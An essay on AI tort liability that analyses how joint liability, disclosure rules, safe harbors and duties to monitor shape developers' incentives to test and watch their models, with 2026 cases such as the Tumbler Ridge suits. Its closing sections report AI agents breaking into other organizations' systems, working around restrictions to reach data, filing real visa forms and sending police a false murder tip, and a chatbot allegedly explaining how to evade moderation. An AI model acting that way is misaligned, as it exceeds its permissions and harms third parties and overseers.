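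Medical studies support the same conclusion. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka that linked joint liability reform to fewer preventable complications, using American hospital discharge records from 1994 to 2007. Currie and MacLeod had earlier found fewer complications of labor after such reforms in a study of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. One explanation is that patients could previously collect all their damages from a wealthy hospital, so careless doctors could avoid paying. After the reform, doctors had more reason to worry about their own share.

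Deployers may behave like those doctors. If every injured customer can collect from the developer, a pharmacy chain may expect to avoid paying and take less care. That counts against joint liability, even though joint liability is fairer to a blameless customer. But doctors usually carry insurance and have careers to protect. Owing a larger share of a judgment it could never pay would not make a startup with no assets more careful. States that limited joint liability often changed other tort rules around the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one reform.

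*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2018) examines how liability affects suppliers. Around 1990, jaw implants made by Vitek began failing in large numbers. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but at great expense, and several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that after these events, patenting of implants fell sharply relative to patenting of other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of materials did not change significantly. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection from liability.

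A frontier developer could respond in the same way by refusing to sell access to pharmacies and hospitals. Deployers and their customers would bear most of the burden, which wouldn't show up in the developer's own research. This supports Ball's worry about suits against the richest company in the chain.

DuPont is an imperfect comparison, however. Implants were a tiny part of its business, so it lost little by leaving, whereas selling access to other businesses is central to what many AI developers do. DuPont also had few ways to make Teflon safer inside a patient's jaw, while a developer can test its model for dosing errors, add a filter and correct flaws after release. Buiten and colleagues argue that liability can encourage such safety innovation and make customers more willing to use the product. Because Galasso and Luo counted patents rather than injuries, their results don't show whether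 patients were better off without the missing implants.

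## Incentives to test a model before release

Suppose a safety test of a new model costs $1 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm, and the test is certain to find it. Fixing the flaw would cost $2 million. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, therefore costs $1.2 million on average and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Skipping the test is clearly negligent under Hand's formula, but it can still save the developer money if other people bear most of the harm. Testing pays only if the developer's share of the harm is more than

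(cost of test + chance of flaw × cost of fix) ÷ (chance of flaw × harm) = $1.2 million ÷ $5 million = 24%

In the pharmacy case, a court that weighed blameworthiness and causal contribution equally might assign the developer 30% of the fault. The developer would then expect to pay $1.5 million if it skipped the test, so it would test. A court that considered only causal contribution might assign the developer 20%, and the developer would save $200,000 by skipping the test.

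The table uses the causal percentages: 20% for the developer, 20% for the fine-tuner, 50% for the pharmacy chain and 10% for the customers.

| Situation | Developer's share of the harm | Expected payment without the test | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20% | $1 million | No |
| Joint liability, all firms solvent | 20% | $1 million | No |
| Joint liability, chain bankrupt | 45% | $2.25 million | Yes |
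| Joint liability, chain and fine-tuner bankrupt | 90% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Joint liability, both bankrupt, developer worth $10 million | 20% | $1 million | No |

Joint liability encourages testing here only if the developer expects to pay another party's share of the damages. A developer with less than $12 million to lose would skip the test even if it were liable for the full $50 million. An indemnity clause can also reduce the developer's share to zero, although a chain that understood the clause would ask for test results before signing.

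These figures are for a case in which the other parties were careless too. If they had all taken care, the developer alone would be at fault, so it would owe the whole loss and have ample reason to test.

### What a test report can cost

Tests often reveal several problems, and a developer may reasonably leave the minor ones unfixed. If one of them later injures a customer, the test report is evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A jury that might have found carelessness could then find recklessness and award punitive damages. Suppose the report adds a 5% chance of a $20 million punitive award. The average cost of testing rises from $1.2 million to $2.2 million, and the threshold rises from 24% to 44%, so the developer with 30% of the fault would no longer test.

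Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious side effect of tort liability. A company that investigates its product's risks can cite the investigation as evidence of reasonable care, but the records can also help claimants prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products. Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test or report. He is more worried about AI because the companies have so much of the expertise, and the public therefore depends on them to discover new dangers, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

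Both sides in *Raine v. OpenAI* rely on the company's testing. The family alleges that OpenAI moved up a launch to beat Google by one day, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed. If OpenAI had never planned a serious evaluation, the family could not have alleged that the company cut one short, but they would have had a simpler argument that it was negligent.

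Frontier developers test their models. They have customers, employees and reputations to consider, and Ramakrishnan accepts that narrow self-interest doesn't explain everything they do. Fear of lawsuits is more likely to affect optional tests and what employees write down about the results than to stop testing altogether.

### Shavell on finding out about risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considers someone who doesn't know whether an activity is dangerous but can pay to find out. According to *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), he found that strict liability leads to the right decisions about both investigation and care. A strictly liable developer in the example would test, because $1.2 million is less than $5 million. If the test cost $6 million, the developer would skip it, which would also be best for society.

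Under negligence, the result depends on what knowledge the court has in mind when it decides how much care was due.

| The court asks whether the developer | Effect on testing |
|---|---|
| tested if it should have, and took due care | Right amount |
| took the care appropriate to what it should have known | Right amount |
| took the care appropriate to what it actually knew | Too little |
| took the care appropriate to the true danger | Sometimes too much |

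A developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't found. If courts considered only its actual knowledge, it could avoid liability by never testing.

Judging the developer by the true danger can cause the opposite problem, too much testing. Suppose the test costs $4 million and the fix would prevent only $30 million of the $50 million harm. After the cost of the fix, the test is worth $2.8 million on average, which is less than it costs. But a developer that found and fixed the flaw would have met the standard of care and would owe nothing for the remaining $20 million. Testing would therefore save the developer $4.8 million on average, so it would test. Shavell and Louis Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about legal advice in the same year. People who meet the standard of care escape liability completely, which can lead them to spend too much on information.

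In American law, ordinary negligence depends mostly on what a reasonable developer would have known, which gives developers a good reason to test. Recklessness and punitive damages depend much more on what the developer actually knew, so this added penalty falls mainly on developers that did test. A developer that fixes everything it finds has little to fear from the penalty, but few developers can fix everything.

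Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve this problem. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, because the claimant no longer has to prove carelessness.

He and Shavell differ mainly over what victims can prove. Shavell's result holds only if the developer pays for the harm whether or not it has investigated. But if only one victim in five could prove that the model was responsible without the developer's records, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $1 million if it didn't test, and would skip the test. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about publishing weights. A hosted model's logs may show that someone used it in a cyberattack, but victims may never learn which downloaded model an attacker used. Strict liability could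 therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to consider that a jury might find its choice careless.

Insurance can also discourage testing. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that a risk-averse company may refuse information about its risk even when that information is free. A company that has not tested its model pays a premium based on the average risk. If it tests, its premium depends on the result, so it may prefer to skip the test and pay the average premium. Insurers could refuse to cover untested models, but they would need to know which tests matter.

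### When developers must publish what they find

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing too. For example, liability aside, a $1 million test might have a 90% chance of a good result, which would bring in $1.5 million of extra business, and a 10% chance of a bad one, which would lose $6 million of business if published. If the developer must publish either result, the test is worth $750,000 to it on average, which is less than the test costs. If it may withhold a bad result, the test is worth up to $1.35 million and the developer will run it.

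Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain that a company loses little by staying silent about a danger, because customers can't tell whether it found one or never looked. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more. Either rule can be better for society, including when companies are liable for negligence.

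In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because customers expect full compensation for any harm and so don't need to know the risk. But money compensates poorly for some injuries, such as liver damage from a painkiller. Customers who know about a danger can also protect themselves, a complication that Polinsky and Shavell discuss using the example of a drug that is safer with meals.

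### Treating the failure to test as negligence

Courts can make ignorance less attractive by holding a developer negligent for omitting a test that a reasonable developer would have run. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability would have courts consider similar questions when they decide whether a frontier model is defective. They would ask whether the testing was reasonable in scope, rigor and independence, including whether the developer had:

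- measured the model's ability to cause serious harm
- given sufficiently independent experts enough time and access to try to defeat its safeguards
- tested it for the high-risk fields in which people would foreseeably use it
- checked that people could control it under realistic conditions
- kept the results, along with any decision to release despite known risks
- tested again after fine-tuning or other important changes

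A developer that expected pharmacies to use its model would probably need to test it on dosing questions. A duty to test again would be especially useful for a fine-tuned copy whose refusals had weakened.

The main objection concerns causation. Weil points out that even if the developer should have tested the model, the customer must still prove that the test would have prevented the injury. The test might have missed the flaw, or the developer might have released the model anyway.

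Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when a defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 American case, a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, but the court awarded full damages. A 1998 case concerned a patient who developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital's pharmacy told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This reasoning works well when a developer skipped a dosing test and the model then made a dosing error, but less well for a complaint that the developer should have done more testing in general.

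Legislatures could also penalize developers for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests considering extra damages when a developer harms someone without having hired independent evaluators, and personal liability for its directors after a catastrophe. In the example with the damaging test report, a developer with 30% of the fault saves $700,000 by not testing. Extra damages of $7 million would cancel that saving, because the 10% chance of a flaw makes their expected cost $700,000. But he doubts that such penalties would be enough, especially for disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

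### Drawing inferences from missing records

The model bill would also require frontier developers to keep records for at least six years after release, including test results and any decision to release despite known risks. If a developer couldn't produce them, a court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. American federal courts generally reserve this penalty for parties that destroyed electronic records to deprive the other side of them, but the model bill doesn't require proof of that intent.

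An adverse inference is a good remedy against a developer that deletes a failed test, but a weaker one against a developer that never ran the test. The court could infer that the testing was inadequate, but the developer might admit this and argue that a test would have found nothing. The bill's inference covers whether the model was defective, not whether the defect caused the injury.

In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a reusable lemonade bottle that had exploded and injured a child. It held that a bottler may have a duty to check such bottles and preserve the results, and that a bottler that fails to do so must prove the bottle was not already defective when it left the plant. A court could similarly require a developer that skipped an obvious test to prove that the test would have missed the flaw.

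Record-keeping rules can discourage testing if testing remains optional. The more complete the records must be, the more a developer has to fear from running a test it could have skipped.

### Safe harbors for audited testing

A safe harbor would reward testing with protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813, a 2025 proposal described by AI Frontiers, would shield developers that complied with standards set by third parties. If this protection covered the problems a test revealed, the developer would no longer risk punitive damages because of the test report, and the threshold in the example would return to 24%. The threshold would be even lower if the protection also covered other harms.

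AI Frontiers warns that there are too few qualified independent auditors, and that companies might engage in "accountability theatre", producing paperwork instead of safer models. A developer would also have little reason to test for anything not on the auditor's list. If the audit didn't cover doses in mixed-language questions, testing them could only produce bad news for the developer, and an injured customer might receive nothing. Under the model bill, by contrast, complying with a regulation or industry standard does not by itself defeat a claim.

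Legislatures could instead keep test reports out of court. Similarly, American states often keep hospital doctors' reviews of one another's mistakes confidential so that the doctors will be candid. But a customer suing an AI developer may have no good evidence besides the test reports.

A narrower safe harbor would be better. It could bar punitive damages for a flaw that the developer found through audited testing and promptly tried to fix, while leaving the developer liable for compensation. Ramakrishnan objects to abolishing punitive damages altogether, because compensation alone can give companies too little reason to take care. The narrower version would keep punitive damages for developers that found a serious flaw and ignored it.

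### Mandatory testing

If the law requires a test, the developer can't skip it to avoid bad news. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules are unlikely to be enough, and that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their models' risks. He would give independent experts or officials the power to check the developers' work.

Legislatures have begun to regulate how developers handle the largest dangers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to defeat the models' safeguards. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, and Illinois also requires independent audits. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary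 ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. But a developer could satisfy most of these rules without testing for more ordinary harms, such as wrong advice about painkiller doses.

Regulators also have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists fire for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and would need more frequent revision because AI models change faster than these products. Liability for omitting obvious tests that are not on the list would therefore remain useful.

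### Test reports in American and European courts

Internal test reports are especially dangerous to a developer sued in the United States. In pretrial discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and test results. A jury may then read that the model failed a test and award punitive damages. Parties in English lawsuits must generally disclose documents that harm their own case too, but English courts rarely award punitive damages, so a bad report usually costs the developer much less.

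German and French judges can order a party to produce particular documents, but claimants can't search broadly through a company's files. Punitive damages are not a serious threat in either country. A developer there has less reason to fear that its own test reports will be used against it, but it may also have less reason to test, because customers will find it harder to prove what went wrong. German courts restore some of the incentive to test when they require a manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault, which would be hard for a developer with no test results.

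Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive brings European court procedure somewhat closer to American discovery. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take the developer's trade secrets into account.

Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if:

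- the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. Even after disclosure, some claimants will find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link because the model is technically complex. They need only show that the defect or link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

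Article 9 covers only evidence that the developer has. A developer that never tested its model would have no results to disclose, so it would avoid the presumption that penalizes withholding them. But it would have a harder time rebutting the other presumptions. A failed test also costs a developer less under the Directive than in an American negligence case, because the Directive allows only compensation and the amount doesn't depend on what the developer knew.

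### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The Directive's defense for undiscoverable defects depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the developer knew or could afford to find out, so a developer can't gain the defense by skipping an available test. If the developer can still update the product after release, the defense also depends on the state of knowledge during that period.

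Courts have interpreted the same defense narrowly under the older directive. In 2001 an English judge ruled on claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before Britain began routine screening. The judge rejected the defense because the medical profession already knew that some blood carried the infection, and held that this knowledge was enough even if no test could yet identify the infected bags. Developers likewise know that models sometimes recommend wrong doses. On the same reasoning, they would be liable for such an error even if no available test could have found the question that triggered it. The defense would be more useful against a kind of harm that no researcher had described.

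Member states may exclude the defense, within limits, and Finland and Luxembourg did so under the older directive. Without it, developers would be liable for harm from some flaws that no existing test could reveal. This would give them a reason to invent better tests, though not to run existing ones more often. With the defense, a developer that publishes a new testing method makes it harder for itself and its competitors to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable.

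In 1998, the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar studied a related choice between judging new products with hindsight and judging them by the knowledge of the time. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer, he found that either approach can lead to too much or too little care. The one exception was that judging manufacturers by the knowledge of the time gave them the right incentive to invest in safety devices before sale.

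Goeschl and Pfrommer add that some dangers appear only once people use a product. They cite a study claiming that more than half of approved drugs turned out to have serious side effects that pre-release trials had missed. If strict liability stopped people from using a new technology, nobody would learn whether it was safe, so a carefully designed negligence rule might work better.

In their model, this argument is strongest when the technology's immediate benefits don't justify its expected harm and the main reason to use it is to learn more. If enough people should use it for its immediate benefits, their use can produce the same information under strict liability. The argument could therefore support leniency for an experimental medical agent, but it is a weak reason to excuse the developer of a general-purpose model that millions of people already find useful.

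## Incentives to monitor a model after release

Some flaws escape every reasonable test. Suppose a developer tested its model properly, but two months after release pharmacy customers begin complaining about the model's advice on a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen. The model leaves out the remedy's acetaminophen when it calculates how much of the painkiller a customer may take. The developer was not careless when it released the model, but it may be careless now, depending on what the law requires it to notice and do after release.

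### Duties that continue after the sale

German courts require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. A manufacturer must evaluate complaints and actively look for problems, for example by following accident reports and scientific publications. If it finds a danger, it must warn users and may have to stop sales or recall the product. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered a motorcycle that became unstable at high speed when fitted with another company's fairing. It held that manufacturers may have to watch for dangers that arise when customers combine their products with other firms' accessories. A developer that sells a fine-tuning service encourages customers to make similar combinations with its model.

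The duty has limits. In a 2008 case about nursing beds with dangerous electric drives, the same court held that the manufacturer did not have to pay to refit the beds, because a warning was enough for the owners to deal with the danger.

American law is narrower. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement on product liability, a seller must warn customers after the sale only if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four conditions:

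- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know of the risk
- a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them

According to the Institute's commentary, constant monitoring is too burdensome for most products, with prescription drugs as the main exception. A seller generally needn't recall a product unless the government orders it to. Some states don't recognize even the duty to warn.

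The narrower liability rule for past sales makes sense for manufacturers that lose track of their products after selling them, such as a toaster maker. It fits a hosted model poorly because every conversation passes through the developer's servers, and the developer can deliver a correction to every customer overnight. A court might also decide that the developer supplies the model afresh with each answer, in which case ordinary negligence would apply instead of the narrower rule.

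The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise while they still control the product, including defects caused by the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. It contains no separate duty to monitor. A developer that never looked for the problem with cold remedies would be as liable as one that looked and missed it. The recitals add that a manufacturer is not liable if it supplied an update that the owner failed to install.

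| | German duty to observe | American duty to warn | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Review complaints and usage, then correct or restrict the model | Warn business customers, who are easy to reach | Liable for later defects and missing safety updates |
| Hosted fine-tuned copy | Also watch for dangers that customers' training creates | Warn the fine-tuner and probably the deployer | Same, and the fine-tuner may be liable too |
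| Downloaded weights | Follow public reports of flaws and altered versions, and publish warnings | Probably no more than a public notice | Unclear, but probably not liable if the downloader ignores a corrected version |

A developer can reduce most of these monitoring duties by publishing its model's weights and losing contact with the people who download them. German law leaves such a developer with the most monitoring to do, because it can still read public reports about popular modified versions.

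### Who sees the problem, and who would report it

The developer sees traffic from all its customers, so it can spot a pattern where each pharmacy chain would see only a single odd complaint. The chain knows what else its app shows patients, and only the patient knows about the liver damage.

The developer's and the pharmacy chains' shares of fault affect whether they tell each other about the flaw. Suppose the flaw will cause $2 million of harm, spread evenly over 40 chains, or $50,000 at each. Investigating a complaint and reporting it properly costs a chain $18,000. The developer needs only one report to find the flaw, and correcting it costs $500,000. The table applies the three ways of dividing fault in the pharmacy case, assuming each party expects its share to stay the same.

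| Basis for the shares | Chain saves by reporting | Does it report? | Developer saves by correcting | Would it correct the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness alone (chain 30%, developer 40%) | $15,000 | No | $800,000 | Yes |
| Causal contribution alone (chain 50%, developer 20%) | $25,000 | Yes | $400,000 | No |
| Equal weight (chain 40%, developer 30%) | $20,000 | Yes | $600,000 | Yes |

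The best split depends on the costs, but one that leaves either firm with almost nothing to pay will usually fail. If an indemnity clause makes the chains pay for everything, the developer has little financial reason to read their reports. Even with a good split, each chain may wait for one of the other 39 to spend the $18,000. The developer could solve both problems by paying for useful reports.

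Juries can also adjust the shares of fault according to how each party handled complaints. A chain that hid complaints would bear more of the fault for later injuries, and a developer would bear more if it ignored a chain's report than if it never received one. This gives a chain a much stronger reason to report than a fixed percentage does. It may also lead cautious chains to forward every complaint, however trivial, so that the developer receives thousands of warnings and doesn't have time to read them.

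Customers have less reason to report flaws. A customer who notices that a recommended dose is double the limit on the packet, and doesn't take it, gains nothing by telling anyone. An injured customer may sue, but the developer then learns of the flaw months or years late, and a confidential settlement can prevent the other chains from learning of it.

### When a company sees a threat

Monitoring creates a different problem when it reveals that a user may hurt someone. American courts generally impose no duty to protect a person from someone else's violence unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. The best-known exception comes from a 1976 California case in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the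 intended victim. California later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person.

If developers have a duty to act only on threats they know about, they can save money by not monitoring. Suppose a developer's users will carry out four attacks, each causing $10 million of harm. Monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent three of them, but reviewers would see the fourth user's messages and misjudge them. The developer would pay nothing if it didn't monitor, but if it did, it would pay $2 million and might also be sued over the fourth attack. Basing liability on what a reasonable developer would have seen would reverse this incentive, because a developer that didn't monitor could owe $30 million for the three preventable attacks.

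Such a rule would amount to a duty to read users' conversations, and American lawmakers have avoided imposing such a duty even to detect child sexual abuse. Online services must report any images of this abuse they find, but they don't have to search for them.

European law relies more on duties to report. In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented must report it to the authorities or the intended victim, and failing to do so is a crime. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Both rules apply to a company only once it has information about a possible crime, so they also give it little incentive to look for such information.

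### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account, but she opened a second one. The ban came in June 2025, after she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Employees debated alerting the police, but the company decided against it. Sam Altman later wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted them.

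Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. Teachers, students and a principal filed further suits on September 2, alleging that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team for rejecting recommendations to call the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

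British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on September 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. It wants damages for costs such as a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

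In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. It can't say quite the same in the Tumbler Ridge case, because its staff had reviewed the shooter's account. Instead it argues that what they saw did not require a call to the police. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI also denies having a therapist's duty to warn.

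The comparison between therapists and company reviewers is partly sound. A therapist is trained to judge how dangerous a patient is and can ask more questions, while a reviewer sees only text from someone who may be writing a novel. But the reviewer has a complete record of the conversations, and the company can close the account. A court could impose a narrow duty that begins when a company's trained staff conclude that a threat is serious. It should not treat the company's referral threshold as the legal standard, because companies could then reduce their liability by raising the threshold.

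The claimants also argue that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, a claim that does not depend on a duty to warn. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) mentions a press report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to avoid moderation and make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI replies that the claimants quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

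No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The company filed its motion to dismiss some weeks before a less redacted version became public on December 7, IT之家 reports. In September, it had argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Where the cases are heard could affect how much OpenAI pays. In California, it would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, even though the shooter can't pay hers. British Columbia makes each wrongdoer liable for a blameless victim's whole loss, but Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at under C$500,000.

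### The privacy objection

A duty to report threats conflicts with users' expectation of confidentiality. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) places this conflict at the center of the dispute. The main difficulty is that attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. Software flags 9 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the false alarms and one of the correct flags. The police receive 108 names, 8 of which belong to people planning an attack.

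A company that owed damages for every missed attacker, but nothing for false alarms, would report too many people to the police. Suppose monitoring stops eight attacks, but strangers also review the private conversations of 10,000 innocent people flagged by mistake. If the reviewers dismiss 99% of these false alarms, the police make 100 unnecessary visits, which many people would accept to stop eight attacks. If they dismiss only 90%, the police make 1,000. Some users would also stop telling chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts, and so would no longer see suggestions to get help.

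Privacy law does not always excuse a developer that fails to warn the authorities about a dangerous user. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts what American online services may disclose, lets them give messages to the authorities if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited this law when it asked to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on December 3 that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT at all. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons.

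### Corrections as evidence

A developer that corrects a flaw after an accident might fear that the correction will look like an admission. American federal courts therefore exclude later safety measures as proof of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the developer added a dose filter the following week, the customer with liver damage couldn't cite it as proof that the developer should have had one before. But the customer could cite it to rebut a claim that a filter wasn't feasible.

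The rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence protects the developer of a model less than the owner of a machine in one factory, because it covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If the developer corrected its main model on Tuesday, and an older copy it had left uncorrected injured someone on Thursday, that person could use the correction as evidence. Many courts also admit a company's investigation of an accident even though they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. California's Supreme Court went further in 1974 and allowed evidence of later repairs in strict product liability cases.

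The EU Directive offers a related protection by barring courts from finding a product defective solely because the manufacturer later released a better version or an update. English and German judges have no comparable rule of exclusion, but they decide most of these cases without a jury and can allow for hindsight themselves.

### Keeping logs and reading them

Both developers and claimants can use logs as evidence. OpenAI's count of 1,800 refusals comes from the same conversations that the Tumbler Ridge claimants quote against the company. A pharmacy chain's logs might show that its assistant displayed a specific warning, or that it had recommended the same toxic dose to 50 other customers.

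The EU's AI Act generally requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An injured person in California usually has two years to sue, so a company that keeps logs only for the European minimum could delete them before it hears of the claim. Keeping everything longer exposes more private conversations to hackers and lawyers, and EU data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations early but keep those connected to a complaint or a safety alert.

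Keeping logs does not prevent harm if nobody reads them. The law firm Lowenstein points out that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations' systems, the victims did not identify the activity themselves. The developers held the main evidence but reviewed it only after something unrelated prompted them to.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence of how long such discoveries can take. After three intrusions by its models came to light in July 2026, Anthropic found a fourth in August that dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report begin when a company knows of an incident, and that the search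 shows how much it can take to find one.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, including cases where models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was told to fill in a practice copy of a government form and used the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. The department counted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August.

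Most of the delay in reporting the false murder tip came before Anthropic knew about it. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic took another nine or ten days to tell the Philadelphia police, on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. This tip was far too minor to qualify, but Anthropic would have met that deadline, because it starts at discovery and doesn't limit how long discovery takes.

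These incidents did little damage, so they would support few claims for compensation. But they suggest what a court might ask after a worse one. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its tests. In an American negligence suit over one of those cases, a claimant couldn't use the new tools to prove that Anthropic had been careless, unless Anthropic argued that earlier detection had been impossible.

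### The White House demand

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded the same day. It said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement named no penalty for companies that don't comply. A claimant might still cite it as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, but ignoring it would not be negligence per se because a press statement is not a statute.

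A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on reporting incidents. According to Hoefer, it covers incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses, and the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate causes. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November.

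Existing reporting laws have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials thought even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU law does not require an independent investigation. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that similar future incidents may not be reportable in the EU either. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo urged Congress at a Senate hearing in September to make developers disclose their incident logs to third parties.

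Hoefer points out that a candid incident report, like a failed test report, can help a claimant prove fault. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Such limits could reduce fines but would not stop victims from suing.

Aviation has a more developed version of this bargain. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA have generally avoided penalties. NASA removes their names, and the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Legislators could similarly keep AI companies' reports of near misses out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who is later injured. A developer would lose little by reporting a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time.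 A customer who took the same dose a month later could still obtain the logs showing that the developer knew.
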